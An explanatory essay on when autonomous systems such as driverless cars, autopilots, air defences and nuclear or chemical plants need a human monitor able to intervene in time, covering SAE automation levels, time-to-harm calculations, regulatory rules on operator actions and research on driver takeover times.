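# Deciding which autonomous systems need a human monitor able to intervene quickly

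## What it means to monitor a system with scope for rapid intervention

An autonomous system takes in information about its surroundings, chooses a response and carries it out without a person directing each step. Cars, aircraft autopilots, air defence batteries, share-trading programs and software agents all do this to some degree. Engineers, employers and regulators have to decide which of these systems are safe only if a person watches while they run and can step in within seconds.

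A monitor is a person who watches a system or its surroundings in order to intervene at once if the system goes wrong. A driver using a driver-assistance feature that steers and holds the speed is a monitor. The driver has to watch the road the whole time, because the feature cannot recognise every hazard, and has to correct the steering at once if the car drifts towards a barrier. Someone reading in the back of a driverless taxi is only a passenger, and if a sensor fails, the taxi has to get itself out of the traffic.

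### What a person can be there to do

People take other roles around autonomous systems besides these two, and it helps to rank them all by how much the system depends on the person.

At the highest level of control, a person approves each action before the system takes it. A banking app that asks the customer to confirm every payment works this way, and so do some weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), describes border "sentry" guns that pick out human targets by themselves but need a person to authorise firing. Because the system waits for approval, a slow approver usually causes delay rather than danger. But the engineer John McDermid argues in the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019) that an approver whose only information comes from the system itself may end up just clicking "OK".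 A judge who receives a computer's sentencing recommendation is better placed because they can check it against case law.

Monitoring reverses the default, so the system carries on unless someone stops it. SAE International, an engineering standards body, gives an example in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). A driver gets out near a parking space and holds down a button on the key fob while the car parks itself. When a dog wanders into the car's path, the driver lets go of the button and the car stops.

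The next role is that of the receptive user, who need not watch but must respond when the system gives a clear signal, like a cook in the next room who comes when the oven timer rings. A still less demanding role is to help after the system has reached a safe state, meaning a condition it can hold with little risk. An engineer who frees passengers from a lift stopped between floors has this role. So does the remote assistant in another of SAE's examples. A driverless car stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a person looking through its cameras sees that it is an empty bag and tells the car to go on. The car does all the driving throughout. A few minutes' delay does little harm if the car has stopped somewhere safe, which may not be the case on a busy motorway.

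Someone who only reviews a system's actions afterwards cannot stop them. A householder checking a bank statement, for example, can only dispute a charge already made and prevent the next one. Some people have no monitoring role at all, such as the riders on driverless airport shuttles, which have run for decades on closed tracks that keep other traffic out.

### Monitoring is different from being ready for an alarm

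People most often confuse the monitor with the receptive user, since both may sit in the same seat with the same controls. SAE International illustrates the difference with a fire alarm. Someone who hears the alarm and leaves the building was not necessarily monitoring it beforehand, but was receptive, meaning able to turn their attention to the signal when it came. By contrast, a driver using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, has to watch both the road and the cruise control, and must not wait for an alert.

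The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed a legal framework for self-driving cars in Britain in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), which identifies three things to monitor: the driving environment, the condition of the vehicle, and the way the automated system is driving. SAE uses a separate term, "supervise", for watching combined with responding. A monitor in the sense needed here does both, because watching alone does not prevent harm.

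The distinction matters most when the system fails without detecting the failure. If a car's radar breaks and the car detects the fault, it can alert the person in the driving seat and keep driving, more slowly, for the several seconds that person needs to take over. But if the software mistakenly classifies a closed lane as open, it detects no fault and sounds no alert. Only somebody already watching the road would catch this silent failure, because a receptive user relies on an alert to know when to take over.

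Some cases fall between the two. SAE expects a receptive user to notice some failures without an alert, such as a tyre blow-out that pulls the car to one side, but not the glass falling out of a wing mirror. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission took the stricter view that a self-driving car must be safe even if its user responds only to clear and timely demands from the car. The British statutory test also depends on whether a person needs to monitor the vehicle.

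### The six levels of driving automation

SAE's taxonomy is best known for its levels, numbered 0 to 5, which sort driving features by how person and machine share the work. In the table, "operating conditions" means the places, speeds, weather and so on for which the maker designed the feature. Engineers call this the operational design domain.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who acts when the feature cannot go on |
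|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1, driver assistance | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2, partial automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3, conditional automation | System | System | Person in the driving seat or a remote user, when the system asks |
| 4, high automation | System, within its operating conditions | System | System, by reaching a safe state |
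| 5, full automation | System, anywhere a typical driver could drive | System | System, by reaching a safe state |

By design, a car needs a monitor up to Level 2, a receptive user at Level 3, and neither above that. But the level alone is not enough to decide whether a car needs watching.

An SAE level of driving automation records which jobs the manufacturer intends to leave to a person, not whether anyone is able to do them. SAE International states that no set of tests can establish a feature's level. The user of a Level 3 feature who has fallen asleep still has the role of standing by to take over, despite being unable to do it. A prototype meant for Level 4 remains Level 4 while a test driver sits with a foot near the brake, so a Level 4 car may have a monitor, and may need one. The levels also don't rank features by merit or safety.

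### In, on and out of the loop

Outside the car industry, people more often talk about a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. The loop is a control loop, the engineering term for a cycle of sensing a change and responding to it. *The "Out-of-the-Loop" concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) traces one of the earliest uses to a 1972 patent for automated aircraft control, which described leaving the controller out of the loop while a computer directed the planes. The patent did not define the phrase, and later writers have used it in conflicting ways. Some consider drivers out of the loop when they let go of the wheel, while others say this happens only when they stop paying attention. Specialists who met to agree on a definition found that they disagreed about what the loop itself was.

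One set of definitions for driving is based on physical control and monitoring. A driver who is steering and watching is "in the loop", one who has handed over the steering but still watches is "on the loop", and one who does neither is "out of the loop". In debates about weapons and AI, by contrast, "in the loop" usually means that a person approves each action, and "on the loop" that a person supervises and can override the system.

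Even with agreed definitions, the labels describe an arrangement without specifying how much time the operator has to intervene. According to the ICRC, supervision on the loop requires the operator to have continuous situational awareness, enough time to intervene, and a means of doing so, such as physical controls or a permanent communication link. Situational awareness is knowing what is around the system, what it means and what is about to happen. McDermid's University of York post adds skill, which fades when people rarely use it.

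An operator can be on the loop and lack any of these. People supervise robots in deep space or on the sea floor because signals take too long for direct control. The same delay rules out quick rescue, and the arrangement works only where the supervisor can predict well ahead what the robot will meet. The ICRC notes that air defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft before operators could switch the systems off. Intervening can also be more dangerous than leaving the system alone. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, and a sudden change from autopilot to manual flight can be catastrophic if the pilot does not know what the aircraft is doing.

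### Two ways to get the decision wrong

One mistake in deciding whether a system needs a monitor is to rely on a person who cannot help. The air defence operators are an example, and so is anyone who has to catch a fault that does its damage faster than a person can react. This wastes the monitor's salary, and it may also lead a designer to leave out automatic protection that would have worked. When something goes wrong, people are likely to blame the monitor. Drivers face this risk too, because people find it harder to watch a task passively than to do it.

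When nobody can intervene in time, the important decision is whether to let the system run at all. The University of York post describes two kinds of protection that people can build and check beforehand. One is an automatic off switch, such as the one that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. The other is for systems that cannot simply switch off and must keep working until they reach a safe state, which may take a car a few tens of seconds but can take a ship days. This second kind is harder to vouch for because the system must operate safely with something already broken.

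The opposite mistake is to leave out a monitor who is needed. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, may be a recent example. It began driverless freeway trips in California in November 2025. In spring 2026 its cars repeatedly failed to recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, and the company paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles. The cars returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that three of them drove into a construction zone on November 5, and that the next day another tried to get past Highway Patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On November 11 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard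 to public safety".

Waymo says that the recent construction-zone encounters caused no injuries or collisions, and nobody has shown how often a person at the wheel would have braked in time. Still, this looks like a failure that a monitor could catch, because signs and flashing lights mark a construction zone for human drivers, and the software did not recognise what they meant. In the CBS News report *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger whose taxi drove through such a zone in May describes seeing the signs, the lights and police in the distance as the car sped up. This is a single account of a frightening ride, but it describes the passenger noticing from the back seat what the car had missed.

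Trying to avoid one of these mistakes can lead to the other. A regulator worried about the second may require a person at every set of controls, and will then make the first wherever that person has no time to act.

### One function, in stated conditions

After the ban, Waymo continued to carry passengers on city streets with nobody at the wheel. It suspended public freeway rides in every market and put trained specialists in the driving seat for freeway testing. Whether a Waymo car needs a monitor therefore depends on the type of road. For now it needs one on freeways, though the company and its regulator accept that it can drive on city streets without one.

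A person's role in an ordinary car can also change with the feature in use. SAE International assigns levels of automation to features, not vehicles, and describes a single car that offers Level 1 cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. The same person might monitor the car on the open highway, be a receptive user in the traffic jam, and be away from the car while it parks.

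Whether a system needs a monitor depends as much on its operating conditions as on its function. An airport shuttle can do without a driver because barriers keep almost everything unexpected off its track, while a far more sophisticated car on an open road in bad weather may still need one. The ICRC's general rule is that the more complex the task or the environment, the greater the need for direct human control, especially where failure could kill. A decision to do without a monitor should therefore specify the task, place, speed and weather it covers, and should lapse when these change. California's terms for reopening the freeways to Waymo are specific in this way. CBS News reports that the company must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road.

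Whether a particular function needs a monitor in its stated conditions depends on five questions, taken in order. How long after a failure begins can someone still prevent the harm? Can a person notice the failure, understand it, decide what to do and act early enough for the action to take effect within that time? Will that person still be paying attention when the failure begins? Would having a monitor reduce the total harm, including any harm the monitor causes? Does the law require a monitor regardless of the other answers?

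## How long a failure takes to cause harm

Some failures cause harm within a second or two, and others take hours. A monitor can help only with those that leave a person time to act. The time to harm runs from the start of a failure until nobody can prevent the harm.

### Listing the failures

A system can fail in many ways, and some failures cause harm sooner than others. Assessors therefore start by listing the ways a function can fail in its stated operating conditions. For each one, they record how long it takes to cause harm, whether the failure is silent or announced, whether anyone can undo the harm, and whether the system can reach a safe state by itself.

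Chemical engineers already work this way. For a quantity such as the level of liquid in a tank, they list what could make it too high or too low, the consequences and the safeguards. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (2017), by the safety consultant Bridges, reproduces part of one such study for a group of storage spheres. If operators do not switch away from a sphere that is running low, the pumps it feeds lose their supply. An alarm warns the operators, who then have more than 60 minutes to switch. The study team counted this response as a possible safeguard, provided the operators had written instructions and practised once a year.

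With a silent failure, some of the time to harm passes before anyone notices, and if nobody is watching all of it may pass.

People have longer to intervene when they can undo the harm. If a warehouse robot puts a box on the wrong shelf, a weekly stock check may be soon enough to correct the mistake. But a later check can't undo a crushed hand, so someone would have to stop the robot before it injures the worker.

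Nobody needs to watch for a failure that the system reliably detects and can deal with by reaching a safe state in time.

### The time condition

A monitor can prevent harm only if

intervention time + margin < time to harm

A human monitor can protect against a failure only if the failure takes longer to cause harm than the intervention time plus a margin. Intervention time is the time a person needs to notice the failure, understand it, decide and act, plus the time the action takes to work. The margin allows for slower people and worse conditions than the assessors tested. Even when there is enough time, the monitor may not prevent the harm, because they may be looking elsewhere.

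A car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h or 67 mph) when its sensors miss a ladder lying in the lane 90 metres ahead. At constant speed, the car reaches the ladder in 3 seconds. Hard braking on a dry road slows a car by 7 metres per second every second, so the car needs 30² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 64 metres, to stop. That leaves the driver 26 metres, or 0.9 seconds, to see the ladder, recognise it and get a foot onto the brake. Swerving may need less distance, but it is dangerous if the next lane is occupied.

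Now suppose the same car misreads a worn lane marking and drifts sideways at 0.5 metres per second towards a barrier 0.9 metres away. It will hit the barrier in 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 seconds. Although this is less than 3 seconds, the driver may have a better chance, because a small turn of the wheel corrects a drift much faster than brakes stop a car. But only a driver who is already watching the road, with hands on or near the wheel, could steer away in time.

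In a third case, the car recognises roadworks 900 metres ahead that it cannot drive through. It has 30 seconds, so it can issue a transition demand, a signal telling the person in the driving seat to take over within a set time. A receptive user may be enough here. If the software does not recognise the roadworks, it gives no signal. A driver who is watching the road may still have most of the 30 seconds to react, but someone reading a book gets no warning. Waymo's failures in freeway construction zones appear to be of this kind.

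| Failure at 30 metres per second | Time to harm | Silent or announced | Can the car reach a safe state alone? | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen obstacle 90 metres ahead | 3 seconds | Silent | No, because it has detected nothing | Automatic braking with a separate sensor, or a lower speed |
| Sideways drift with 0.9 metres to spare | 1.8 seconds | Silent | No, because it has detected nothing | A second system that checks lane position, or a driver with hands on the wheel |
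| Roadworks recognised 900 metres ahead | 30 seconds | Announced | Yes, if it can leave the traffic | A receptive user, or nobody |
| Roadworks not recognised | Up to 30 seconds | Silent | No, because it has detected nothing | A monitor, or software that recognises roadworks reliably |

In every row the harm is a crash, which nobody can undo, but a monitor is a good safeguard against only some of these failures. A person put in the driving seat to deal with the roadworks can do little about the ladder, so the car needs automatic protection against obstacles whether or not it has a monitor.

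Changing the operating conditions can also change the answer. At 15 metres per second, the car takes 6 seconds to reach the ladder and needs 16 metres to stop, so the driver has 4.9 seconds to respond instead of 0.9.

Other failures take longer to cause harm. A ship that loses its engine and drifts at 1 metre per second towards rocks 1,800 metres away will take 30 minutes to reach them, long enough for an engineer on another deck to hear an alarm and come. In a narrow channel, the same ship might have a minute. An insulin pump that delivers too much insulin also leaves some time, because even fast-acting insulin takes several minutes to begin lowering blood sugar. The wearer cannot remove the insulin but can eat sugar to counter it. Because the wearer may be asleep, a glucose sensor with a loud alarm is more useful than asking someone to watch the pump.

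### When a nuclear plant may count on an operator

Nuclear engineers have been writing the time condition into rules for decades. A plant's owner must present a safety case, a documented argument that the plant is safe, and the regulator must decide whether that argument may rely on an operator taking an action in time. Engineers call relying on an action in this way "crediting" it.

The American standard for this is ANSI/ANS-58.8. Its current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. An industry white paper that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (2008), annotated with its staff's comments describes how engineers used an earlier edition. They divided the response into three intervals:

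- **Indication** runs from the start of the event to the first sign of it in the control room.
- **Diagnosis** runs from that sign to the earliest moment at which the safety case may credit an action.
- **Manipulation** is the time needed to operate the controls, with at least one minute for each separate operation.

The total time depends partly on what counts as a separate operation. Under the white paper's proposal, opening two valves and starting a pump would count as one operation if the controls share a screen, and as three if the operator has to move between screens. The task would then take at least one minute in the first case and three in the second.

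An earlier edition, quoted by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, describes these times as minimum values that the plant's design must provide before a safety case may credit the operator's action. They are not predictions of how fast operators work. NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) also quotes a condition that operators may perform a safety action only where a single error in one manipulation would not take the plant outside its design requirements.

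Inspectors from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expect automatic protection against any fault that needs a response in less than about 30 minutes, according to ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024). The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example of the minimum time to allow for operator actions in the control room, and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant. Operators may step in sooner to start a safety system or restore one that has failed, but during the 30 minutes they should not be able to switch off a system that is working correctly and still needed. ONR reasons that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an event begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation.

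Regulators do not all start timing a failure at the same point. ONR counts from when the operator receives an indication, while the association of western European nuclear regulators counts from the event that causes the fault. When the American white paper listed actions that operators must complete in "less than 15 minutes", NRC staff asked in the margin when the 15 minutes began. If a failure is silent, all the available time could pass before the operator receives an indication.

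#### Allowing for a bad day

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) covers actions that operators take outside the control room during a fire. It distinguishes feasible actions, which operators can complete in the time available, from reliable ones, which different crews can complete repeatedly in varying conditions. A single successful drill, or one success in three attempts, shows that an action is feasible but not that every crew would succeed in an emergency.

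The NRC assembled a panel of six experts to estimate how much extra time operators need to act reliably, and gave them worked examples. In one example, a fire threatens a cooling system. Two operators collect instructions, walk to separate rooms, disconnect the power to several valves and close another valve by hand, while the control room switches pumps. The example assumes that a drill of these steps takes 24 minutes from the start of the fire. The panel members then added time for obstacles a drill might leave out, such as water on the floor, poor radio contact and a nervous or less able crew. Their totals ranged from 28 to 46 minutes.

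The panel agreed that the time available should be at least twice the time measured in a well-run drill. The NRC did not make this a rule. It had considered requiring a margin in fire regulations that it later abandoned, and it warns analysts not to assume that a factor of 2 is always right. The panel was also judging tasks that last tens of minutes, so its factor may not suit a steering correction. Applied to the drifting car, the factor would require the driver to notice and correct the drift within 0.9 seconds in a test.

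The time available is uncertain too. A fire may disable equipment almost at once or smoulder for a long time before it does, and the NRC expects analysts to allow for both. *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024), a conference paper on nuclear operators, warns that a single figure for the time a crew needs can hide the risk created by differences between crews and between plant conditions. A crew that is fast enough on average may still be too slow on many occasions.

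#### Cases and criticisms

Plant owners have sometimes assumed without good evidence that operators could act in time. At Salem Unit 2 in New Jersey, the owner changed the procedure for switching the emergency cooling system to a new water supply, and assumed that operators would have 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small leak. NRC inspectors found in 1997 that the owner lacked adequate test evidence for the worst case, in which a valve fails to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crews who were timed had never faced it. The owner's analysis also left out the time operators might lose to mistakes.

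The owner of the Prairie Island nuclear plant in Minnesota relied on a doubtful assumption about how long operators would have to prevent harm. Tests showed that an emergency water intake could not supply enough water after an earthquake, so the owner planned for operators to shut off less important equipment. The plan gave them time to do this by assuming that a separate canal would survive for at least an hour, although the canal was not designed to withstand earthquakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took enforcement action.

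In 1995 the NRC's independent advisory committee on reactor safety opposed using the standard's 1994 edition to decide which actions should be automatic, because the technical basis for its times was not available for review. The committee repeated the concern in a letter, NRC's *Proposed Resolution of Generic Issue B-17* (2000). ONR also acknowledges that the 30 minutes in its own rule does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need. The rule is a design principle, meant to make engineers build safety systems that can work without operator action for a while.

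NRC staff also objected to the white paper's claim that two separate alarms would let operators begin the emergency procedure after spending almost no time on diagnosis. The staff called this unrealistic because the failures in question would set off many alarms at once. The campaign group NIRS opposed the proposed fire rule altogether, arguing in 2005 that operators should not replace physical fire protection. It noted that most of the more than 400 public comments on an earlier draft had also opposed the substitution.

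Figures for how often operators fail are less certain than the times. For a 1982 estimate described in NRC's *Item B-17*, analysts assumed that automatic controls fail about once in every 10,000 times they are needed, and that trained operators fail about once in 100 in the stressful early period and once in 1,000 later. The analysts used these figures to assess whether more automation was worth its cost, and they acknowledged very large uncertainties. The NRC eventually closed the question without new requirements because it judged that better training and procedures had dealt with the concern.

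### When an alarm counts as protection in a process plant

In oil refineries and chemical plants, the term "process safety time" means something close to time to harm. PTQ's *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), a trade publication, describes the usual sequence. A quantity such as pressure moves outside its normal range and sets off an alarm. If nobody corrects it, the pressure reaches a higher level, at which an automatic system shuts the process down. The unsafe state lies beyond that level. An operator who responds to the alarm can avoid an expensive shutdown, and the automatic system remains as a backup if the operator is slow.

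Engineers sometimes want to count the operator's response as a separate layer of protection. Bridges recommends that the time allowed for the response be at most half the process safety time. It should also be more than 5 minutes if the operator can do everything from the control room, and more than 10 if the work is out in the plant. Under these limits, the response counts only if the process safety time is over 10 minutes for control-room work or over 20 for work in the plant. The trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* requires only that the time to act not exceed the process safety time, which leaves no margin. Bridges's limit of half the process safety time has the same effect as the nuclear panel's factor of 2, though it too comes from professional judgement.

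The layer also has to be independent of whatever went wrong. An operator whose mistake caused the problem does not count as protection against it, because the tiredness or confusion behind the mistake may remain. The alarm should not depend on the equipment that failed either. *Role of Alarm System in Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes an example from the 2003 edition of IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants. The alarm there counts as a layer because it runs on a different controller from the one regulating the temperature.

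Under *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a system's owner can ordinarily claim that an alarm with a human response reduces the risk of a major accident by a factor of up to 10. The owner must therefore assume that the combination fails at least once in every 10 times it is needed. An owner who claims more has to treat the alarm, the operator and the equipment they use as a full safety system under IEC 61511. The guidance, last updated in 2020, relies on the 2017 British edition of that standard and the 2015 edition of IEC 62682, which covers alarm management. ISA-18.2 is the American counterpart of IEC 62682. Alarms that protect against major accidents need more training, testing and documentation than ordinary ones.

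Some engineers doubt that operators respond successfully to alarms even 90 percent of the time. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, points out that someone may have disabled or suppressed the alarm, and that the response may depend on two people. According to an engineering conference paper, *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a disproportionate share of process plant incidents involved an action that came too late or did not go as planned.

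The safety consultancy exida's *Use Alarm Management to Make Your Plant Safer* assumes, in one example, that cooling water fails once every two years and that the operator misses 20 percent of these failures. The operator would then miss one every 10 years on average. At 10 percent, it would be one every 20 years. Either may be too often if the result is a fire, so engineers add other layers of protection.

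To bring operators' failure rate below 10 percent, Bridges recommends that they practise the response until it is second nature, since they often have no time to look up a procedure. Each operator may need to drill the response to each alarm once a year. Few drivers ever practise responding to a failure of their car's automation.

By these standards, no driver would count as protection against any of the failures in the car example. A car at 30 metres per second covers 18 kilometres in the 10 minutes that Bridges's limits imply. But a driver can often see the danger through the windscreen, while a plant operator may have to work out what is happening from many instruments. ONR accepts that simpler tasks can justify less than 30 minutes, and gives the example of crane operation. The crane driver is already controlling the load, the possible faults are few and obvious, and the right response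 is always to stop the crane.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A car driver's task is like the crane driver's in some ways, but stopping is not always the right response. An automated car that stops in a live motorway lane may end its own failure, but it becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. If a following driver travelling at 30 metres per second first sees the car from 90 metres away, that driver has 3 seconds to avoid it, the same as in the ladder example.

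Stopping in the lane can still be the least bad choice, for example if the car has lost all its sensors and would otherwise keep driving without them. The failure list should therefore record where the system can stop, how long it takes to get there and how long it can safely stay. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that slows by 2 metres per second every second takes 15 seconds and 225 metres to stop, and may have to change lanes on the way. Its steering, brakes and some of its sensors have to keep working throughout, despite the fault that made it stop. A bridge or tunnel may have no hard shoulder to stop on.

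An aircraft has no safe state in the air, so a pilot or an automated system has to keep flying it until it lands. The time a failure takes to cause harm also changes during the flight. At 10,000 metres, an airliner that begins to fall at 50 metres per second would reach sea level in 200 seconds, although the crew would have to start recovering well before then. On final approach, an airliner 60 metres up and descending at 4 metres per second is 15 seconds from the ground. A fault that leaves the crew time for a checklist at 10,000 metres may therefore need an immediate response during the approach.

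For other systems, stopping is safe only for a while. Switching off an insulin pump prevents an overdose, but a wearer who depends on it needs insulin from another source within hours. A ship with a fault may be able to hold its position until help arrives, as McDermid notes in the University of York post, but a ship near rocks with no working engine may not.

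## How long a person needs to intervene

Intervention time depends on the person as well as the failure. Researchers have measured it mostly in drivers taking over from automated cars. Most of those drivers were receptive users who read or played games until the car alerted them, but some of the findings also apply to monitors.

### From noticing to the action taking effect

A driver who is reading on a phone when the car issues a transition demand goes through six stages before the danger is over.

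| Stage | What happens | How researchers can time it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | The driver hears, sees or feels the alert | First movement of the eyes |
| Looking back | The driver puts the phone down and looks up | First glance at the road |
| Understanding | The driver works out what is wrong and where the other vehicles are | Glances at the road and the mirrors |
| Deciding | The driver chooses to brake, steer or leave the car alone | Seldom visible |
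| Acting | The driver's hands and feet reach the controls and move them | Sensors in the wheel and pedals |
| Waiting for the action to work | The car slows or changes course | The car's speed and position |

The stages can overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still working out what is happening. A monitor already watching the road does not have to look back at it, but may be slower to notice a failure that sets off no alert. A remote monitor also has to wait for the network.

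Most experiments report the takeover time, which runs from the alert, or from the appearance of a hazard, to the driver's first deliberate use of the controls. Many researchers count this as the moment when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake a tenth of the way down. Takeover time therefore excludes the last stage, the manoeuvre itself. At 30 metres per second, a car covers 90 metres during a takeover time of 3 seconds, then needs another 64 metres to stop. The driver therefore needs the alert at least 154 metres before the obstacle, or 5.1 seconds away at that speed.

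### Holding the wheel is not the same as being ready

*Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?* (Wintersberger, Green and Riener) distinguishes "sufficient" control, when a driver is physically able to steer and brake, from "full" control, when the driver has also regained situational awareness. Most experiments measure only sufficient control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, reports that the time drivers take to get their hands back on the wheel hardly changes from one situation to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A driver may grip the wheel just as quickly in heavy traffic as on an empty road, although the traffic takes longer to understand.

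Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, analysed how 37 drivers in a motorway simulator behaved after the automation handed control back to them. In one drive the automation switched off after every six minutes of use, and in another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for 10 seconds. In both drives, drivers made few steering corrections for about 10 seconds, then a great many, and their steering settled only after 35 to 40 seconds. Their gaze was fairly steady after the regular handovers but stayed erratic for up to 40 seconds after those triggered by looking away.

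The automation in this experiment gave no advance warning, which may have lengthened the delay. A driver who takes the wheel after 3 seconds may still be steering unsteadily half a minute later, and could struggle to avoid a second hazard in that period. The result does not mean that drivers are unable to avoid an obstacle for 40 seconds.

### How long drivers take

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) provides the largest body of evidence on takeover times, pooling 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The experiments yielded 520 average takeover times, one for each set of conditions. These averaged 2.72 seconds but ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

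Because many of the experiments compared two conditions directly, Zhang and colleagues could estimate what difference each condition made.

| Condition | Compared with | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | Less time available | 1.35 seconds longer |
| Holding a device | Hands free | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Visual task, hands free | No task | 0.29 seconds longer |
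| Eyes closed | Alert, with no task | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Alert by sound or vibration | Visual alert only | 1.41 seconds shorter |
| Any takeover request | No request | 0.58 seconds shorter |
| Second takeover | First takeover | 1.00 second shorter |

The figures for closed eyes and for the type of alert rest on five or fewer experiments each. Age made no consistent difference.

Drivers took over more slowly when they had more time. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast people can act from how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking over, so a slower takeover can be a better one. In their statistical model, which holds other conditions equal, the average takeover time is 2.15 seconds in urgent situations, such as a collision no more than 8 seconds away, and 3.43 seconds when there is little urgency.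 Holding a phone also slows drivers, because they have to put it down first. Zhang and colleagues recommend that drivers not be allowed to hold anything if they might have to take over urgently.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied takeovers without time pressure, as when a car is about to leave the motorway. They told 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when they felt it was safe. Eriksson's thesis, *Control Transitions in Highly Automated Driving*, gives median takeover times of 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for drivers reading a magazine. The longest takeover lasted 25.8 seconds, and that driver was not reading. Because nobody had to hurry, this shows how long people may take when an alert does not call for a quick response, not that anyone needed 25 seconds.

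In a newer review of 51 studies, Sekadakis and Yannis also found that drivers take longer to take over when they have more time, by 1.8 percent for each extra second. They associate urgent requests with takeover times 37 percent longer and heavier traffic with shorter ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the reverse for both. Both reviews partly compare experiments that differ in many ways at once, so neither settles these disagreements. The effect of available time is better established because researchers have varied that time within single experiments.

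People who are supposed to be watching the road respond sooner than this, but not immediately. Eriksson's thesis cites an experiment in which the automation failed just as the car ahead braked. Drivers using adaptive cruise control took an average of 2.1 seconds to brake, and those who also had steering assistance took 2.5 seconds. Drivers of ordinary cars take about 1 second to respond to sudden braking. The ladder example allowed only 0.9 seconds, so even an attentive monitor would probably hit the ladder. The drifting car allowed 1.8 seconds, but Zhang and colleagues left out experiments that required a hand on the wheel, so their averages are weak evidence of whether a driver could correct the drift in time.

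### Waking up takes longer

Some future cars may let the person in the driving seat sleep. In *From Sleep Mode to Drive Mode*, Diederichs, Hermanns and colleagues (2025) measured how long people take to take over driving after a nap when nobody hurries them. Nine people completed 33 drives in a simulator. They switched off the automation an average of 1.5 minutes after the alarm, and the longest delay was about 3.5 minutes.

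*Resync* (2021), a paper about waking sleeping passengers, summarises experiments by Wörle and colleagues in which 60 seconds appeared to be enough for a sleeping driver to take over, while drivers given only 15 seconds drove significantly worse. Researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute estimate that a driver who has been asleep needs longer, at least two minutes, and that one resting with closed eyes is ready after about 10 seconds, according to heise's *Eyes closed in the autonomous car*.

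How deeply someone slept seems to matter more than how long. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes simulator data in which the length of the nap had little effect. Takeover times rose clearly only after the lightest stage of sleep, but drivers made more errors after waking from deeper stages. Timing only the takeover would have missed those errors.

These experiments are all small, but in all of them the delay after sleep is far longer than the few seconds a distracted driver needs. A sleeping person can't protect against any failure that does harm within about a minute, however loud the alarm.

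### Why averages mislead

Most people take over in a little less than the average time, but a few take much longer. A common model for this pattern is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the times follow a bell curve.

Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1.5 seconds. The bell curve of the logarithms then has

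σ² = ln(1 + 1.5²/3²) = 0.223, so σ = 0.472

μ = ln 3 − σ²/2 = 0.987

where μ is its centre and σ its spread. The logarithm of 5 is 1.609, which lies 1.32 spreads above the centre, and about 9 percent of a bell curve lies beyond that point. So about 9 percent of people take more than 5 seconds. By the same calculation, about 0.3 percent take more than 10, which is the minimum warning in UN Regulation 157, an international rule for automated lane keeping.

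Now keep the mean at 3 seconds and double the standard deviation.

| | Standard deviation 1.5 seconds | Standard deviation 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Median | 2.7 seconds | 2.1 seconds |
| People taking over 5 seconds | 9% | 15% |
| People taking over 10 seconds | 0.3% | 3% |
| Time within which 99% take over | 8.1 seconds | 14.7 seconds |

When response times have the longer tail, more than ten times as many drivers miss a 10-second limit, although the average time is the same. The median driver is slightly faster, so an engineer who compared the two alerts by their medians would choose the more dangerous one.

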